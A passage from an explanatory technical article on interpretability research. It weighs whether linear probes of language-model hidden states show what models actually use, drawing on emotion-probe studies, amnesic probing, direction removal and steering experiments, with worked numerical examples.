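With Llama-3-8B at layer 13, the average output of the ambition probe rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it afterwards. Averaging all the vectors from the start of the story removed the pattern. By the first linking sentence, that average covers ten unrelated sentences. The vocabulary that sufficed to classify a short text is therefore not enough to locate one sentence in a story.

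The result is encouraging, but it is an average over 50 stories, smoothed over ten words, at a layer chosen because it showed the pattern best. It does not include a false-positive rate for individual stories. A probe that classified 90% of each kind of sentence correctly would produce, on average, 1.8 true positives and 3 false positives per story.

### Emotions across different kinds of text

A probe trained on one kind of text may fail on another, and this matters more for a probe trained on single words. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, compared tweets, dialogues, people's descriptions of emotional events, and scenarios that a language model wrote without emotion keywords. They studied six emotions, including anger, fear and surprise.

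A second version of the event descriptions masks the emotion words. On Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes identified the emotion with up to 73% accuracy when the words were visible and up to 67% when they were masked, compared with 17% for guessing. Most of the information the probes could read therefore came from the rest of the description. Asking the model which emotion the text expresses raised the best accuracy to 81% with the words visible and 73% with them masked. For tweets, the same question raised it from 57% to 81%, so a probe's score depends heavily on what the model has been asked to do.

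To test consistency, Maheswaran and Desarkar computed a direction for each emotion from each set of texts. They paired texts expressing the emotion with texts expressing another, subtracted the last-token vectors, and took the direction along which these differences varied most. A direction got a pair right if the text with the emotion scored higher, so guessing would give 50%. They then applied the directions from the keyword-free scenarios to the other texts. These are averages over the emotions for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

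| Texts | Directions from the same texts | Directions from the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions | 93 | 93 |
| Event descriptions, emotion words masked | 92 | 93 |
| Dialogues | 88 | 89 |
| Tweets | 75 | 79 |

The borrowed directions did at least as well everywhere, even though the test pairs in the middle column reused texts that had helped to set the directions. Each figure comes from the best layer for each emotion, so all the figures are somewhat too high. *Emotions Where Art Thou* also reports emotion directions that carry over, in this case from rewritten sentences to eight datasets in five languages.

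Ranking pairs is easier than detecting an emotion in a single text, because it needs no threshold. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, 93% accuracy on pairs corresponds to 85% on single texts at the best threshold. If only 1% of texts express the emotion, only about 5% of the texts flagged at that threshold would express it. The pairs also contrast one emotion with another, whereas most running text expresses no emotion.

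For probes trained on emotion words, the study makes it more plausible that one direction could work for both named and implied emotions, but it doesn't test this. All its directions come from whole texts, and the model had to answer a question about the emotion, so the last vector may partly represent the word the model was about to produce. Directions from different texts agree most in the middle and later layers. In the early layers of Gemma-2-9B, they sometimes pointed in opposite ways, so a word-list probe from an early layer is a poor candidate for text. A direct test would be to apply an envy probe trained on words to the public texts of Abdelwahab and colleagues.

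Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, instead used a word list to generate text. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about characters who feel that emotion. To get a direction for each word, they averaged the model's vectors over that word's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions along which the model's vectors varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

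They then tested 12 of these directions on prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died. Each direction generally matched the prompt written for its emotion. In a stricter test, they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, from safe to dangerous. The emotion scores changed with the dose, which would not happen if the probes responded only to emotional vocabulary.

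These examples are hand-picked, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate for ordinary text. But the method needs little more than a word list and a model that can write, so a researcher with a list of emotion words could train on such stories instead of on the words.

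## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose that the place-name probe does well on new words, with a lemma-grouped split and well-matched negatives. It is tempting to conclude that BERT uses the category, but the argument has four steps:

1. The probe predicts from a word's hidden vector whether the word is a place name.
2. The probe's direction w therefore carries the category itself, and not something that tends to accompany it.
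3. Later layers take information from that direction.
4. That information changes BERT's predictions.

The test score supports only step 1. Step 2 fails when a probe can read a category only because the category correlates with something the model uses. BERT has to predict hidden words, and information about which words often follow "in" and "from" helps it do that. Place names follow these words more often than most words do. A probe could therefore pick out place names fairly well from a layer that held only this information, even though nothing in BERT would depend on whether a word names a place.

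Step 3 can fail even if the direction carries the category. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use the property a probe decodes. Each layer mostly adjusts the vector it receives, so information can pass through the network without affecting anything. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues built datasets that didn't require particular linguistic features and found that probes still detected those features.

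### Removing a direction

To test steps 3 and 4, researchers change the hidden vectors and see what happens to the predictions. The usual change removes the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The fraction measures how far h extends along w, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Afterwards w·h′ = 0 for every word, so the old probe gives every word the same probability. The full test has four steps:

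1. Run sentences through the model and record its predictions.
2. Remove w from the hidden vectors at one layer. Train a new probe on the result, and if it still beats chance, remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe can read the category.
3. Let the remaining layers run on the changed vectors and record the new predictions.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare the damage.

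The four invented words from the section on linear readability show how this works. Their probe direction was w = (1, −1), so w·w = 2. For "London", w·h = 3 − 2 = 1, and h′ = (3, 2) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (2.5, 2.5). Two models could produce these same vectors but process them differently. In the next step, model A subtracts the second number from the first, while model B adds them.

| Word | h | h′ | Model A, before and after | Model B, before and after |
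|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | 1, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Tuvalu | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 1, 0 | −3, −3 |
| table | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | −1, 0 | 3, 3 |
| gusset | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | −1, 0 | −5, −5 |

A probe scores 100% on both models because their vectors are identical. Removing w eliminates everything model A was computing but does not affect model B. A new logistic regression on h′ gets two of the four words right, so no second round is needed.

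More generally, if a later step computes u·h, removing w changes the result by

−(w·h)(u·w) / (w·w)

The change is large only if the vectors have large components along w and the later step is sensitive to that direction, and a probe's accuracy does not guarantee either condition.

The random directions in step 4 matter because deleting almost any direction does some harm. In the example, removing the arbitrary direction (0, 1) would change model A's result for "Tuvalu" from 1 to −1 and for "table" from −1 to 1. Removing one random direction out of 768 would do far less harm, but step 2 can remove hundreds of directions.

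*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that intervening along a direction in which the vectors barely vary can fail to change the model's output as intended. It compares linear probes fitted without regularisation, ridge probes, and directions found by searching for an effect on the model's output. On Llama-2-7B, the unregularised probe had an intervention loss of 13.7 (lower is better), the same as making no change. The loss was 7.1 for the ridge probe and 6.4 for the search. The vectors varied far less along the unregularised probe's direction than along the other two.

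The ridge penalty was chosen because it gave the lowest intervention loss, so the ridge probe's success is partly a result of that choice. More worryingly, held-out scores don't always reveal that a direction is useless for intervention. They did on Llama-2-7B, where the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on new data. But on the second testbed, based on a hidden Markov model (a simple statistical model of sequences), the unregularised probe predicted new data about ten times more precisely than the ridge probe, yet intervening along its direction had no effect.

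### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known removal experiment on BERT-base. They labelled words in running text with six properties. Five were grammatical, and the sixth, named entities such as people, places and dates, was closer to a word list. For each property, they removed directions from the last layer's vectors until a linear probe scored within one percentage point of always giving the most common label. They then had BERT predict each word from the changed vector.

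In the main version, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted 94% of words correctly with nothing removed. The table's values are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | BERT, random removal | BERT, probe-guided removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
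| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe finds phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, but BERT doesn't need the information at this point, since removing it does no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are too few to support a firm conclusion.

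Removing the 133 directions for named entities lowered BERT's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for random directions. BERT's last step therefore relies on something in those directions. Elazar and colleagues removed all the entity types together, so the result doesn't show that BERT needs the distinction between places and everything else.

They also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the evidence is weaker than the 87-point drop suggests. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal.

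A second control checks whether removing the property also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained only its final step. Accuracy returned to at least its original level for named entities and the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

The test most like a word-list probe removed a single yes-or-no distinction, such as nouns against everything else, over 60 rounds. Removing the noun distinction lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 57.0% to 55.8%, and removing the verb distinction lowered it to 55.6%. Random removal left accuracy between 56.1% and 56.5%, so removing either distinction lowered it by less than one point more than random removal did. Removing the distinction for determiners such as "the" lowered accuracy to 51.0%. Probes read nouns and verbs easily, but BERT seems to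 predict most words well enough without a linear distinction between nouns and other words.

The effect of removing a category from a lower layer is harder to interpret, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probe scores on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 after removal from the upper layers. So if removing places from layer 3 does no damage, BERT may have recovered the category from the rest of the vector or from neighbouring words.

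The layer where a probe reads a property most accurately may also differ from the layer where the model uses it. With hidden words, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the upper layers. The place-name probe's peak accuracy at layer 8 is therefore a poor guide to where BERT uses information about places, if it uses it at all.

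### Three dimensions for verbs, four for nouns

Amnesic probing removes everything that a linear probe can find. To remove as little as possible, Hernandez and Andreas looked for the smallest set of dimensions from which a small neural network could still tell kinds of verb apart, such as past tense and "-ing" forms. Three dimensions were enough for verbs, and telling singular, plural and proper nouns apart took four.

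They then removed one set or the other from BERT's last layer and tested subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where the noun nearest the main verb differs in number from the subject. They hid either the subject or the verb and compared BERT's probabilities for the correct and incorrect forms of the hidden word.

Without the noun dimensions, BERT was worse at choosing between "author" and "authors", but its choice of verb hardly changed. Removing the verb dimensions had the opposite effect. Each removal serves as a control for the other, since general damage to the vector would have affected both choices. BERT also still predicted nouns and verbs in the right positions. Its total probability for nouns in the subject position went from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun dimensions, and its total for verbs in the verb position went from 0.54 to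 0.50 without the verb dimensions.

This is stronger evidence that BERT uses the information than the large drops in amnesic probing, because such a specific effect came from less than 1% of the dimensions. However, the evidence concerns grammar. The dimensions distinguish forms of nouns and verbs, and the experiment doesn't test whether BERT uses meanings such as "place" or "food". The probe was also nonlinear, although it read from a linear subspace. When Hernandez and Andreas repeated the test with the iterative linear method, they found the same pattern with larger and less controlled effects.

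### When removal damages something else

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) challenges all removal guided by a probe. It proves that a probe can rely on unrelated features even when the concept alone would give it perfect accuracy, because a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes will use any feature that widens the gap. In an invented example, each word is represented by two numbers, one for how strongly it is a place and one for how common it is. The probe will use the second number as well as the first if doing so widens the gap between places and other words.

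| Word | Vector | After removing (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (common place) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Nauru (rare place) | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| atoll (rare, other) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| chair (common, other) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the first number separates the places from the other words, and the nearest words lie 1 unit from its boundary. But a probe with w = (1, 1) also separates them, and all four words lie 1.41 units from its boundary. Logistic regression with a weak penalty would therefore end up close to (1, 1), even though places in this list are no more common than the other words.

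Suppose a later layer uses only the second number, not places. Once the researcher removes (1, 1), "Reading" and "atoll" have identical vectors, so the layer can no longer distinguish the common word from the rare one. The predictions get worse, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the layer was using places.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training classifiers on data in which a concept had only one value, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removal should not have affected this classifier, but repeated removal reduced its accuracy to chance whenever the removal data contained any correlation between negation and contradiction. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

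Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where the concept was sentence length, a classifier that had ignored length began to depend on it after some rounds of removal, because the projection had mixed information about length with the information the classifier used.

Comparing with random directions does little to rule this out, since they would mostly miss the feature that the probe's direction damages. Giving the labels back to the model is a better check. In the example, telling the model that "Reading" is a place wouldn't restore the information about how common the word is, so the damage would remain and the researcher would notice. But the check becomes less useful as the correlation between the concept and the other feature grows, because the labels can then repair more of the damage.

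The most practical reply is to remove the concept without training a probe. Mean projection removes the direction between the average vectors of the two classes. In the example, these averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so it removes the first number and leaves the second unchanged. One round is enough, because logistic regression cannot learn to separate classes with equal averages, as in the benchmark experiment by Sahoo and colleagues. LEACE, a related method, equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible.

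*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares these two methods with iterative removal in three cases. In two of them, removing random directions harmed the model more than iterative removal did, so the original method would have given no evidence that the model uses the information. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, and in all three cases models recovered better from these methods than from iterative removal when the labels were restored.

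Mean projection still depends on the word lists, because along with the concept it removes any other average difference between them, such as word frequency. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing any removal method on a model known not to use the concept, which the method should leave unharmed.

Even a successful removal doesn't show which part of w mattered. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a probe's direction into features. The probe separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B, rather than detecting a word category. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

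### Do models with better probe scores behave better?

If models use what probes read, one might expect those with higher probe accuracy to do better on related tasks. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this for syntax in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), using 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which, then compared the probes' scores with the models' results on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

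None of the three probes significantly predicted the overall results. The best-known probe accounted for about 5% of the differences between models, which could easily be chance. Only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to, correlated significantly with any probe.

Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result because of a control probe they trained to predict how similar two words are in GloVe. The probe had nothing to do with syntax, yet it significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

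They also checked, sentence by sentence in four difficult sets, whether the probe found the link that seemed essential to the correct choice, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two coin flips match.

These results are a good reason not to rank models by probe accuracy, but they don't show that the models ignore syntax. Agarwal and colleagues didn't change any vectors, and a sample of 32 models is too small to rule out a modest relationship. Two models might also use the same information and differ on BLiMP for other reasons. The study doesn't cover meaning categories.

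### Where the training loss is sensitive

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (November 2026), Wang, Mallinar and colleagues measured whether a probe's directions matter to a model's training objective. They studied 12 properties at 19 stages in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five properties were statistics such as word frequency, and four were syntactic. The other three were named entities, broad meaning categories of nouns, and broad meaning categories of verbs, which are close to what word lists test.

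Their measure starts from the gradient g, which gives the effect on the prediction error of a tiny change to each number in a hidden vector. Let U hold the k perpendicular directions that a probe uses, in a model with d numbers per vector. The share of the squared gradient that lies in these directions is

π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

where the sums run over many words of text. Random directions would capture a share of k/d on average, so Wang and colleagues define

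engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

They then compute the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels, and subtract it:

Concept Energy = engagement for the real task − engagement for the control task

For example, the part-of-speech probe in Pythia-410M uses 15 of 1,024 directions, or 1.5%. If those 15 directions captured 6% of the squared gradient, the probe's engagement would be about 2. If the control probe's directions captured 3%, its engagement would be about 1, and the Concept Energy would also be about 1.

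From step 64 of training onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 90% of measurements for Pythia-1B (100% for noun categories and 90% for verb categories) and 87% for Pythia-410M (98% for noun categories and 84% for verb categories). The prediction error is therefore more sensitive to the directions of these word categories than to directions that only help a probe memorise words.

Wang and colleagues also report that Concept Energy usually peaks before probe selectivity rises fastest, in 11 of 12 tasks for the smaller model and 9 of 12 for the larger. This result depends on using the first peak, and many curves had several. When they instead used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point preceded the fastest rise in selectivity in only 4 of 12 tasks for each model.

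Probe results and the model's output also changed differently during training. Pythia-410M's output was closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but a probe could still read word frequency just as well. For subject–verb agreement, the probe improved fastest around step 297, while the model's output improved fastest around step 1,414.

Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. Concept Energy measures only how sensitive the later steps are to the direction w, but the formula for removing a direction shows that the effect of removal also depends on how far the vectors extend along w. And because the directions come from a probe, they may represent something that correlates with the category rather than the category itself.

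### Pushing a word towards another category

Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing one. Li and Subramani did this for inflection, such as past tense, in the models whose layers they had probed. To turn "jumped" into an "-ing" form, they took the average vector of "-ing" words, subtracted the average vector of past-tense words, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector for "jumped". In most models and layers, this easily changed the word's category.

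But Li and Subramani measured success with their own linear classifier, not the model's output. If u is the classifier's weights for "-ing" minus its weights for past tense, adding λd changes the difference between the two scores by λ(u·d). For any classifier that tells the two groups apart on average, u·d is positive, so a large enough λ always succeeds. At λ = 1, the average past-tense vector becomes equal to the average "-ing" vector. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured classifier performance and not what the models write. Their experiment shows that the classes are arranged simply, but it can't show that the model uses that arrangement. It also covers only grammatical forms.

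In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024) judged concept directions by their effect on the model's output. Many of their concepts are close to word lists. One group of directions represents the countries where cities are located. To make Llama-2-7B treat London as a French city, they subtracted the "located in England" direction from the vector for "London" at every layer and added the "located in France" direction. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

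They obtained directions in three ways. One was a linear probe, and another was simply the average vector of the words in a category. In their own method, they approximated how the model gets from "Paris" to "France" with a linear formula and ran the formula backwards from "France". These are averages over several dozen relations, in percent:

| Source of the direction | Correct classifications | Successful edits |
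|---|---|---|
| The model's own mapping, reversed | 81 | 78 |
| Linear probe | 73 | 69 |
| Average vector | 70 | 55 |

The probe's directions changed the answer in more than two-thirds of cases. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can respond to a direction learned from a word list. The reversed mapping did better on both measures, presumably because it starts from what the model computes as well as from which words belong together. The averages may be better than their results suggest, because all the vectors had the same length and averages for different countries probably share a large common part, which cancels when one is subtracted from another and leaves a smaller edit.

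The criterion is lenient, because an edit that merely disrupts the old answer can put the new one ahead. Edits along random directions would help show how often that happens. The relations also include grammar, common sense and social biases, so the 69% covers more than places. Success in adding a direction shows only that later layers respond to it. The model might still answer correctly without that direction, using information stored elsewhere in the vector, and checking this requires a removal test.
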